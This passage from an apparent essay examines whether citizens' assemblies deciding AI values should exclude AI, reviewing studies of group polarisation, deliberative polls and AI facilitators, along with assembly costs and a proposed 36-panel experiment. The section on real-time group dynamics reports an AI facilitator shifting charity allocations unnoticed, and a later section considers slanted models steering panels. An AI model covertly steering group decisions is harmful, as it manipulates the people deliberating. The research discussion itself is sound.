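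Surveys from before late 2022 are the nearest substitute. The General Social Survey has been conducted in the United States since 1972, and the World Values Survey has covered many countries since 1981. Both record how people answered questions about religion, family, trust and freedom before chatbots were common. If a panel's answers to the same questions differed sharply from the earlier answers, organisers would have reason to look for the cause. A sudden change among heavy AI users, but not among light users of the same age, would be especially suspicious.

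But old surveys can't show what caused a change, and values also change for reasons unrelated to chatbots. In Gallup's polls, support for legal same-sex marriage among Americans rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021. Treating the 1996 figure as the public's real values would have meant dismissing 25 years of argument and experience as contamination. Using a 2021 survey as the standard for 2026 could repeat that mistake.

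The older survey questions also don't cover much of what a panel would have to decide. Before 2022, hardly anyone asked the public whether an assistant should contradict a grieving user or keep a teenager's secret. Most people had no reason to have an opinion on these questions until they had used a chatbot, so they may never have held a view that AI hadn't influenced. Surveys also collect short answers without the reasons behind them, which a panel needs when two values conflict.

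People in 2021 were also already influenced by software, because recommendation algorithms had been choosing much of what they read and watched for more than a decade. An old survey can show that opinion has moved since a certain date, which makes it easier to notice when AI is being trained on values that AI helped to form. But whether the change was an improvement is a value judgment, and the people making it will have lived with AI too.

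## Does cutting a group off make its judgment better or worse?

A group's judgment probably depends more on its members and their information than on whether it is isolated, but hardly anyone has tested this directly. Like-minded people who talk only to each other tend to become more extreme, while mixed groups with balanced information usually don't. Excluding AI can deprive a group of useful help, but it also removes an influence that members may not notice.

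### What isolation can add and take away

Isolation may improve judgment by making members more independent of outside opinion and letting them concentrate on the question. If the discussion is also secret, they can speak frankly without fear of reprisals. But the group may lack facts that an outsider would have supplied, and nobody outside can correct its mistakes. Members who have only each other for company may find it harder to disagree, and tired members may accept any result that lets them go home.

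Whether independence helps depends on what the group would otherwise have listened to. Suppose 11 people have to answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If they all copy a chatbot that is right 60% of the time, they will be right only 60% of the time. But if the chatbot is right 90% of the time, they would do better to copy it. On a question about values, people don't agree on what the chatbot's success rate would mean.

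Excluding a chatbot also doesn't make members independent of each other. If 10 of the 11 members defer to the most confident one, the group's judgment is no better than that person's.

### How to measure quality when there is no right answer

Researchers use several substitutes for a right answer, and each can miss something important. The review in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) lists many of these substitutes.

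| Measure | What researchers check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gained | Whether members answer more factual questions correctly afterwards | Facts may not settle a conflict between values |
| Consistency | Whether members' choices fit together and fit their reasons | A fanatic can be perfectly consistent |
| Balance of reasons | Whether the group discussed the main arguments on each side | Members can mention an argument without considering it |
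| Quality of discussion | Whether speakers justify their claims and respect objections | A polite, well-argued discussion can reach a bad conclusion |
| Stability | Whether members hold the same views months later | Stubborn people also have stable views |

The Deliberative Reason Index measures consistency by comparing members in pairs. Two members who agree about which considerations matter should also rank the options similarly. The Discourse Quality Index scores what people say during the discussion, using criteria such as how well they justify a demand and how they treat counterarguments.

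Many experiments instead measure how much a group's members agree, which is easy to count. But they can agree because they found a good compromise, because some gave in, or because they all became equally extreme.

### Like-minded groups become more extreme

Group polarisation is the tendency of a group to move further in the direction its members already favoured. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment with 63 people in Colorado. Small groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants gave their own opinions anonymously before and after the discussions.

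The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. The two cities moved further apart, while opinions within each group became more alike. The change appeared in the anonymous answers too, so people weren't just going along with the group in public. The experiment was small and had no mixed groups, so it couldn't show whether the same people would have moderated each other.

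There are two common explanations for polarisation. In a group of liberals, most of the arguments anyone thinks of will be liberal ones, so each member hears new reasons for a view they already held. People also like to be seen as good members of their group, and may shift their position when they learn that others hold the view more strongly. Neither explanation requires isolation, and the Colorado groups polarised after a short conversation. But isolation can make the problem worse. Sunstein (2009) argues that a separated group can come to discredit outsiders' information and opinions, and then nothing interrupts the polarisation.

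Mock juries polarise when they set damages. Schkade, Sunstein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked about 3,000 people to judge injury cases alone and then in some 500 six-person juries. Juries whose members favoured severe punishment usually became more severe after deliberating, and those whose members favoured mild punishment became more lenient. Dollar awards mostly shifted upwards. In 27% of cases, the jury's award was at least as high as the highest amount any member had favoured beforehand.

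Those juries were not selected to be like-minded, so mixing people doesn't always prevent polarisation. The difficulty arose partly because jurors had little guidance on how to turn their anger into an amount of money. A panel deciding how large a risk should make a chatbot refuse a request could have the same difficulty.

### Why deliberative polls turn out differently

Deliberative polls, the method that Hewitt and colleagues used as their standard for good influence, were designed to avoid these problems, and they don't require participants to agree. A traditional one brings 200 to 300 people together for several days, according to Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong's *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026). Besides the balanced briefings and the experts, it has moderators, who keep the discussion going but don't give opinions, add information or correct false statements.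 Corrections have to come from the briefing material, the experts or other participants.

Participants typically learn more about the subject, change some of their policy preferences and become more sympathetic to people they disagree with. Some changes are large. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that in one American poll, the share of Republicans who wanted to force undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40%. Many had worried about crime and unpaid taxes, then learned that undocumented immigrants pay several taxes and have low crime rates. The result comes from a book by Fishkin, who invented the method, and the shift is much larger than average. In the polls Hewitt and colleagues examined, the parties moved only slightly closer together.

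*Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and colleagues, looked for polarisation in 21 deliberative polls. Across 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue, it found no regular or strong tendency to polarise. Advantaged members did not regularly pull the others towards their views either. Sunstein (2000), who has written extensively about the dangers of polarisation, accepts that Fishkin's groups don't systematically polarise and attributes this to the setting, including the material on each issue.

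Deliberative polls differ from the Colorado groups in at least four ways: their members disagree, their briefings cover both sides, they have moderators and they don't have to reach a joint decision. Because the polls combine all four, comparing them with Colorado can't show which matters most. Other evidence suggests that at least two of them are important:

- Membership: Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, scored the discussions of 391 three-person groups. Groups in which everyone started on the same side had worse discussions than groups with someone on each side. Chance did not decide which groups were one-sided, however, and most of them discussed the same topic, public broadcasting.
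- Information: Li and colleagues cite research on citizens' juries in which people changed their minds more while gathering information and reflecting than during the formal discussions.

Deliberative polls get their results without strict isolation. Participants keep their phones, and some online polls spread their sessions over several weeks, while people live at home and can read whatever they like. Isolation might still have improved the results, but a group evidently doesn't need it to avoid polarising.

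Organisers of a panel on AI's values would find it harder to bring together a mixture of opinions. They can balance Democrats against Republicans, but if chatbots have given both the same idea of what a good assistant does, the panel will be like-minded about the subject it has to decide. Balanced briefings would then matter more, because members would be unlikely to think of the missing arguments themselves.

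### AI can help a group use what it knows

A group may fail to use facts that its members have. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which each member gets only part of the information needed to find the best option. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three people a task of this kind, in which each group had to choose the best of three candidates for a university job.

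Of the ten facts about each candidate, all three members saw the same four, and each member also saw two that the others didn't. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the group could work out the right answer only by sharing it. In two-thirds of the groups, a language model summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and argued against the emerging choice when agreement came too quickly. The model wasn't told which candidate was best.

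Fifteen of 46 groups without the AI (32.6%) unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 52 of 92 groups with it (56.5%). The result was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. Even when it wrote to the whole group, members mentioned an average of only 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without the AI.

Jurors and panel members also know different things, so an AI-free group could lose something similar. But the experiment didn't include a human facilitator, who could also summarise, encourage quiet members and argue the other side. Córdova and colleagues left one out because most meetings have no facilitator, though a panel with a budget for staff usually would.

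AI can also supply arguments from outside the group. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a program that identifies missing arguments and adds them, and found that it broadened the range. This could help a group that has no other source of new arguments. But the model's output would also determine which arguments count as missing, and organisers of an AI-free panel would want people to decide that.

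### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiments on AI in deliberation tested a system that writes statements a divided group can accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,700 people in the UK took part, usually in groups of five. For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, the procedure took about 15 minutes:

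1. Each member privately wrote a paragraph giving an opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system selected the drafts that would do best in an election.
3. Members ranked the selected drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner.
4. The system revised the statement in response, and members ranked the new versions.
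5. Members chose between the best first draft and the best revision.

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each to mediate. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers allowed for length.

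The experiment showed a modest advantage over amateur mediators, who had no chance to revise their statements after criticism. It did not test professional mediators.

Groups also agreed more after using the system. The gap between the larger and smaller sides grew by about eight points on average, where an 80–20 split is a gap of 60 points. It didn't grow in 75 other groups whose members only read each other's opinions, so seeing other views was not enough. Opinions also converged when members preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that mediation caused the change and that a good human mediator can produce it too.

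The system gave weight to minority views as well as the majority's. Where members disagreed at first, the minority averaged 29% of the group, and its views had a weight of 29% in the first drafts and 36% in the revised ones.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a representative sample of 200 people in three weekly one-hour sessions. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements from the AI had caused these changes. But participants heard no expert witnesses, and the system doesn't check facts, so a group that started with a false belief could end up agreeing on it.

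Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the AI's statements. In a letter described in MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg question what the preference for those statements means. They suggest that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it was objective, when its results depend on its designers' choices.

An AI-free panel could copy part of the method. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. Human staff could write four or five drafts, let members hold a real election and then revise the winner. The staff would need much more time than the AI, which writes a statement in seconds.

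### AI can change a decision without improving it

The experiment closest to value deliberation asked people to divide real money among charities. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether an AI facilitator would help them agree. In the second study, 675 people in groups of three each had three five-minute discussions, one without AI and two with different styles of AI facilitator. The groups that agreed most had more influence over how the researchers divided $7,200 among nine charities.

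The AI didn't significantly increase agreement, but it changed some allocations by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having the AI, mainly because they felt it included everyone, although transcripts showed that participation was no more equal. They also trusted the process more in the conditions where the AI influenced the result.

Parisi and colleagues had not planned to test for this influence, so another experiment needs to confirm it. A human facilitator might also have moved the money. But participants liked the AI facilitator and apparently didn't notice its influence, which is a good reason not to rely on participants' satisfaction when judging AI facilitators.

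An AI that only asks questions before the discussion may be less risky. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, some people spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and a third set watched an irrelevant video. Everyone then discussed a policy in groups of three, without AI.

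Groups with the chatbot had better discussions, with about 62% scoring above the median group in the video condition on the Discourse Quality Index. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed. Opinions changed by about the same amount overall in all three conditions, which is some evidence that the chatbot wasn't steering people.

Writing alone didn't improve the discussions and made people's positions slightly more extreme than watching the video did. Sending panel members back to their hotel rooms to reflect might therefore do less good than organisers expect. The experiment's main weakness is that the same language model questioned participants and scored their discussions. It may have given higher scores to a style it had encouraged, although a second model and a human check of 108 messages produced broadly similar results.

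Using AI could also put people off taking part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, described deliberation tasks to 1,850 Germans and told them, at random, that either a person or an AI would do each one. People were less willing to join when an AI would do the task, and expected a worse discussion. The effect was bigger among those who worried about AI's risks. The events were hypothetical, but a panel on AI's values would be unrepresentative if people with these worries stayed away.

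### Do people lose the skill of deliberating?

Even if AI improves a group's decision, it may leave members less able to make the next one. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, compare deliberation to exercise and list seven abilities that weaken without practice: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. Participants get this practice when a system asks what they value, but not when it drafts their arguments for them. On this view, the Habermas Machine is risky because members don't have to work out a compromise themselves.

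The evidence for this is thin. Chwalisz and colleagues present it partly as a hypothesis and leave measuring these abilities to future work. Enríquez and colleagues cite research linking reliance on AI to weaker independent reasoning, but that research mostly concerns people studying or working alone. Li and colleagues say the results depend on how people use the AI. Their experiment suggests that a chatbot can prepare people for a better discussion the same day, but it doesn't show whether they would deliberate better or worse a year later.

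A small loss of skill would hardly matter for a panel that meets once. It would matter more if panels had to revise an alignment target every few years and their members had become used to letting AI find the compromise.

### Hardly any study tests isolation itself

A direct test would give similar groups the same question and information, then isolate only some of them. None of the studies described here did this. New York's decision to let deliberating jurors go home produced figures on cost but not on the quality of verdicts. The Federal Reserve study measured the effect of publishing transcripts, not of isolation.

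The nearest comparison comes from Finland, where organisers randomly assigned people to discuss drugs and fuel taxes in person with a human moderator, online with a human moderator, or online with software moderating. Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament* reports that opinion moved the same way in all three settings, towards a more liberal drug policy and more sustainable fuel pricing. Gelauff and colleagues, who helped design the software, say that a similar trial in Nepal produced mostly the same result.

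Opinions therefore moved in the same direction whether or not people gathered in one place, but the trial didn't cut anyone off from outside information. The software is also much simpler than a chatbot facilitator. It mainly manages the queue of speakers, prompts quiet members and displays arguments the organisers have already checked.

A trial at the University of Turku in spring 2026 came closer to testing AI-free deliberation. In *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues describe how about 400 students discussed the use of AI in higher education. The researchers randomly varied whether groups used AI to learn about the subject and whether they used it to combine their views. Their abstract gives no results, and they write that there is still relatively little evidence on such uses of AI.

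Even the groups "without AI" in the online experiments may not have been AI-free. Córdova, Li, Parisi and their colleagues all recruited participants through Prolific, where Xu and Malkin suspected some people of using AI even for a simple survey. Participants used their own computers, and some may have had a chatbot open in another window.

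## Could deliberation about AI's values be run on these models?

Organisers could keep AI out of an assembly's meetings at little extra cost, but keeping it out of members' lives between meetings would be much harder. It is hardest to keep AI out of the last stage, when a developer turns the assembly's principles into training material.

Suppose a parliament asks 150 randomly chosen citizens to settle principles for a chatbot that schools will use. One question is whether the chatbot should ever tell parents what a 15-year-old has confided to it. The citizens meet in person for three weekends, each from Friday to Sunday, in one of two ways:

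- Home version: members go home for almost four weeks after each of the first two sessions.
- Residential version: the weekends are consecutive and members live at the venue throughout, for 17 days and 16 nights.

The home version resembles the panel on democratic resilience that the European Commission convened in autumn 2026, which also had 150 members and met over three weekends, though the second was online. There is also a precedent for the subject in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's work with Meta (2024), in which members of the public met online to discuss 38 proposals on how AI should deal with users.

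Chwalisz and colleagues count more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar panels worldwide. None is known to have banned AI, but many met before ChatGPT existed, and others may have had such a rule without publicising it.

### Recruitment and briefing papers

For the European panel, recruiters went door to door in randomly selected places and interested residents entered a draw, according to the European Commission's *Shaping the future of democracy in Europe*. Meeting applicants in person makes it hard to flood the draw with AI-written applications. But it doesn't affect the views members already hold, and a panel that matched Americans' AI use would include about 75 chatbot users, half of them daily users.

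The residential version would lose more people at this stage, especially parents, who may manage childcare for three weekends but not for 17 days.

Organisers also have to protect members from lobbying, and AI companies would have an interest in this panel. Involve's *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?* says assemblies protect members' identities for the same reasons courts protect jurors' identities.

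The people who write the briefing papers could draw on AI. The University of Bath's *How AI could help citizens’ assemblies make well-informed decisions* describes a test of ChatGPT as a source of briefing material. A researcher "interviewed" it and assessed the answers. To exclude AI, organisers could commission a short pack from named writers, who would keep their notes and drafts for inspection. For the Meta discussions, an advisory committee vetted the papers, which gave arguments for and against each proposal. Such a committee can check for balance but can't reliably tell whether a chatbot wrote the first draft.

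### Expert witnesses and note-taking

Organisers can ask experts how they prepared and have members question them live, which would show whether the experts understand their own testimony. Some witnesses would have to be engineers from AI companies, because they know how the system works. These engineers probably use AI every day, and organisers can disclose its influence on them but can't remove it.

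Someone also has to choose which questions the experts answer. If each of 15 ten-member tables submits three questions, an hour's session may have time for only 12 of the 45. Chwalisz and colleagues describe a proposal to have AI shorten the list. The tables could instead rank their questions while staff merge the duplicates, which is slower but leaves the choice with people. By contrast, one German assembly gave members a purpose-built chatbot they could question about what the experts had told them.

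Assemblies may already use AI to take notes. A 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, worked in seven languages and used AI software to summarise its discussions. A facilitator checked the summary, and members received it in their own language at the end of the day. An AI-free assembly would need human note-takers, and interpreters if members spoke different languages. An ordinary audio recorder would let members check the notes.

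### The weeks between sessions

In the home version, members would spend about 50 days at home and nine in session. If they broke an AI ban at the rate ICML reviewers admitted to, about 34 of the 150 would use AI, and more than nine in ten tables would include at least one of them.

Organisers could allow some AI use during the deliberation. They could ban it only in the final week, when its influence would have the least time to fade, or let members use it at home if they kept a diary of what they asked, so that organisers would at least know what had reached the group.

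In the residential version, staff can collect phones on arrival and provide a telephone for calls home. But members are volunteers, so an assembly's organisers can only exclude someone who breaks the rules or withhold their payment, whereas a judge can jail a juror for contempt. Organisers would also need members' agreement to searches before the first session, and some people would refuse to take part.

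Going home also has advantages. A member could ask a teenage daughter whether she would confide in a chatbot that might tell her parents. Her answer may be some of the best evidence the member gets on a question about values, though a judge would treat a conversation like that as contamination if a juror had it.

### Drafting by hand

A large assembly can draft recommendations without AI. When 160 Germans discussed food policy for their parliament, organisers put each draft on a poster with scientific advisers' comments. Members had 90 minutes to read the posters, pin up their own comments and talk to each other and the facilitators. Small groups then worked through the comments, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Kurzbericht Neunte Sitzung des Bürgerrates Ernährung im Wandel*.

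A tired facilitator who has to turn 40 handwritten comments into a clean paragraph in the evening might use a chatbot if there is one on their laptop. Staff should therefore follow the same rule as members and type on computers without AI software. Members should also compare each new draft with the comments before voting on it.

### Ratification and training

A public vote on the principles would expose the decision to AI influence again, as would a vote in parliament, because voters, politicians and their staff all use chatbots. A second randomly chosen panel could instead spend one weekend without AI reading the text and the reasons for it, then accept it or send it back. This would keep AI out of the vote, but almost everyone would be excluded from voting.

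Next, a developer has to train a system on the result. Suppose members decide that the chatbot should keep a teenager's confidence unless there is a serious risk of harm. With constitutional AI, the next steps might be:

1. Company staff rewrite the principle as an instruction for comparing two answers.
2. A language model generates thousands of conversations in which a teenager confides something.
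3. For each conversation, a model writes two answers and picks the one that follows the instruction better.
4. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers like the chosen ones.

In step 3, the model decides whether skipping school or meeting a stranger counts as a serious risk. A jury's verdict also needs someone to carry it out, but the judge and the prison staff are people, and the defendant can appeal.

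Company staff also influence the result in step 1. In 2023 Anthropic and a research group, the Collective Intelligence Project, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Before training, the team removed duplicates, merged similar ideas and reworded the statements to suit the training method.

Members could check the conversion by agreeing on answers to about 200 difficult cases before they leave. Organisers would keep the cases secret and test the finished chatbot on them. If its answers matched the members' on 180 cases, the true match rate on similar cases would probably lie between 86% and 94%. The check would show whether the chatbot had learned what the members meant, though it wouldn't keep AI out of the training.

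### What it would cost

Involve puts the budget for an assembly of 50 to 250 people at £150,000 to £750,000. The German parliament's assembly met for three weekends in person and six evenings online, according to the Deutscher Bundestag, and had a budget of €3 million. Mehr Demokratie's *Die erste Runde im Bürgerrat Ernährung im Wandel* (2024) says the full budget was not spent, though Mehr Demokratie campaigns for assemblies and was defending the cost.

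Budgets can also understate the resources an assembly uses. Fort Collins, Colorado, paid $150,000 for one, but donations and volunteered staff time brought its total value to nearly half a million dollars, according to New America's *Dollars for Democracy*.

For 150 people, the top of Involve's range is about €0.9 million, and the German budget scales to about €2.8 million. The table adds rough estimates for the residential version, based on assumed rates for nights, pay and shifts.

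| Cost | Home version | Residential version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assembly | €0.9–2.8 million | €0.9–2.8 million |
| Ten extra nights per member, at €200 | None | €300,000 |
| Pay for eight extra weekdays, at €150 | None | €180,000 |
| 15 supervisors on duty day and night, at €300 a shift | None | About €220,000 |
| Total | €0.9–2.8 million | €1.6–3.5 million |

The residential version would save two return journeys per member but might add childcare costs. Keeping AI out of the room is much cheaper. Fifteen human note-takers for nine days, at €300 a day each, would cost about €40,000, less than 5% of the lowest total.

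### Where the older institutions differ

A jury usually decides, from a closed record, whether a particular person did a particular thing. A panel on AI's values has to consider family life, religion, work and grief, and its members' own experience counts as evidence. Chwalisz and colleagues say one of the most important moments in Ireland's assembly on abortion came when members heard from people the law had affected. A list of permitted evidence could include invited testimony like that, but not everything members already know about being a parent or a teenager.

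An alignment target needs regular revision, whereas a conclave elects a pope who usually serves for life. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* allows at least two months to secure commitments and design an assembly, and up to two more for the lottery. With two months of sessions, the home version would take about six months, while AI companies release new models several times a year. A permanent assembly with rotating members could respond faster, but its members couldn't live in a hotel permanently.

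Most private organisers can't legally block signals as the Vatican does. In the United States, the Communications Act forbids wilful interference with licensed radio communications, which include mobile networks. In Britain, the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 makes it a crime to use equipment to interfere with wireless signals. A jammer could also stop a neighbour from calling an ambulance.

Even blocking people's own Wi-Fi can be illegal. In 2014 the hotel company Marriott agreed to pay $600,000 after staff at a Nashville conference hotel disabled guests' personal hotspots. Organisers can legally collect phones with members' consent, or meet in a basement with no reception.

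### Pressly's case against AI as a partner

Pressly (2026), in *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, argues that a chatbot couldn't be a partner in democratic deliberation, even if it were publicly owned, free for everyone and at least as good at deliberating as a person. Citizens deliberate as equals because each could have been in the other's position and all must live under the laws they make. A chatbot can't be punished for breaking the law, and its user can close it at any time, which citizens can't do to each other.

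The argument gives a good reason not to let a chatbot join the panel. It doesn't rule out using one to take notes, and Pressly accepts that AI may be useful for sorting and analysing public comments. A panel on AI's values also complicates the point about living with the result, because the panel's decision determines how developers will train the chatbot. Pressly would probably answer that modifying a machine is different from holding someone accountable.

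The second part of Pressly's case is that using chatbots may change people's habits. Someone used to a patient, articulate chatbot may find fellow citizens slow and unreasonable, and may get less practice at judging arguments. People may also become ruder, since a chatbot never walks away. Pressly considers these dangers plausible but unlikely to be catastrophic, and there is still little evidence for them. If Pressly is right, the damage would build up over years of ordinary use, so banning AI from one panel for 17 days would do little to prevent it.

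### DemocracyNext's case for selective use

Chwalisz and colleagues, writing for the research institute DemocracyNext, ask whether an ability survives when someone takes the tool away. People trained on an abacus can still do arithmetic without it. Using this test, they divide the jobs AI might do into three groups:

- Almost harmless: transcription, translation, captions and scheduling, which take no deliberative work away from members.
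- Sometimes worth the cost: a first summary or a shortened list of questions, if members can examine and change it.
- Self-defeating: making sense of the discussion, leading it, or replacing meetings between people.

They like tools that ask questions. After hearing an expert, members of Japanese assemblies have used an app called Cartographer to work out what they thought and what they hadn't understood. Their answers appeared on a screen at each table before the discussion began. But one of the app's developers, Shutaro Aoyama, warns that such a system can put words in people's mouths, and calls this "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience, or how easy software is to use).

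The test measures whether AI weakens members' abilities, which is a separate problem from circularity. Translation is almost harmless by this standard, but a translator must choose between words such as "privacy" and "secrecy", which make a teenager's request sound very different. If the translating model belongs to the company that will follow the principles, that company's product is helping to phrase them. A panel on AI's values therefore has a reason to be stricter about AI use than an assembly on food policy.

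Chwalisz and colleagues also worry about relying on a few AI suppliers, who could raise prices or withdraw a model. An assembly with skilled human staff could carry on without them. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern deliberation with AI properly. An institution that can't judge the tools may find a complete ban easier to administer than a list of approved uses.

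### Letting assemblies settle values but not technical questions

Another proposal would give assemblies only some of the decisions. They would set values and acceptable risks in advance, and later review whether companies and officials had complied. Specialists would investigate technical failures, and officials would handle emergencies within limits the assemblies had set.

Members would decide how serious a danger must be before the school chatbot tells a parent, and engineers would find out how well the chatbot recognises danger. But the two questions affect each other. If seven out of ten alarms were false, members might decide that the chatbot should never contact parents on its own. They would therefore need test results before deciding, and an AI system may have helped produce those results.

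Some supporters of assemblies want them to decide more. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay by Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, on how fast AI should develop. That decision depends much more on technical forecasts than a rule about teenagers' secrets does, so members would rely more on experts.

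### The case that people need AI's help

A panel that meets six hours a day for nine days could consider 216 questions at 15 minutes each, but a popular chatbot faces far more kinds of situation every day. Low, Duys and colleagues argue in *Habermolt* that human attention fundamentally limits deliberation and that AI agents could deliberate on people's behalf, though they say the risks are poorly understood. Tessler and colleagues consider whether AI mediation could let more people take part as equals without making the discussion shallower.

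A panel would be short of time, but so were constitution drafters, who wrote general principles and left courts to apply them. A panel could do the same, although a language model would then do much of the interpreting.

AI could also help without joining the discussion. *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* (Rountree and Gastil, 2026) argues for using it to run hypothetical deliberations that support human judgment. Organisers might run a simulation to find situations their briefing had missed, then have people write up the useful ones. This would break a strict AI-free rule, because a model would have influenced what members discussed. Organisers could reduce that influence by first asking teachers, parents and teenagers to list situations themselves.

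### A test with three kinds of panel

An experiment could help decide between these positions. The Involve's *Frequently asked questions* page prices a local assembly of about 50 people who meet for 32 hours. A researcher could recruit 36 panels of that size, with similar mixtures of age, education and AI use, and randomly assign 12 to each condition:

- AI-free: nobody uses AI, and people prepare all the material.
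- AI-assisted: members can question a chatbot, and AI summarises the discussion and drafts the principles.
- Mixed: AI transcribes and translates, but members argue, draft and vote without it.

Every panel would live at the venue for four days with phones locked away, so that the panels differed only in their use of AI. All would discuss the same questions, including the one about the 15-year-old. The panels would include some members who need translation, because the mixed condition couldn't test translation without them.

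To detect steering, half the panels in each condition with AI would get a model that leaned slightly towards telling parents, and the other half would get one that leaned slightly towards confidentiality. Members would agree beforehand that their AI might be slanted, and learn afterwards which way it leaned. Without this step, a difference between AI-assisted and AI-free panels could mean either that AI had steered members or that it had helped them think.

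Researchers would survey members before the briefing, on the last day and six months later. They would also survey similar people who had not attended, to see how opinion changed without the panels. Outside readers who didn't know which panels had used AI would judge the principles. At six months, members would also discuss a new question without AI, to test whether their skills had changed.

The experiment needs many panels because one persuasive member can sway a whole panel. If panels' average opinions typically differed by about 5 points on a 100-point scale for reasons unrelated to AI, 12 panels per condition would usually reveal an effect of 6 points or more. Comparing the two slants within one condition would leave six panels on each side, which would usually reveal only effects of about 8 points or more. At Involve's lowest price, the 36 panels would cost £5.4 million.

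| Result | Position it would favour |
|---|---|
| AI-assisted panels move towards their model's slant | Keeping AI out of deliberation about its own values |
| Mixed panels do too | A stricter ban, covering transcription and translation |
| Members of AI-assisted panels deliberate worse six months later | Pressly's warning about lost skills |
| Mixed panels write better principles than AI-free ones and show no slant | DemocracyNext's selective use |
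| AI-assisted panels write the best principles, cover more situations and show no slant | The view that people need AI's help |
| Panels agree with each other on values but make errors on technical questions that specialists avoid | Limiting assemblies to values |

If all three conditions produced the same principles, it could mean that a ban makes too little difference to be worth imposing. It could also mean that AI had already changed the participants' opinions as much as it was going to, because the members of all 36 panels would have lived with it for years before they arrived. The experiment wouldn't show which explanation was right.
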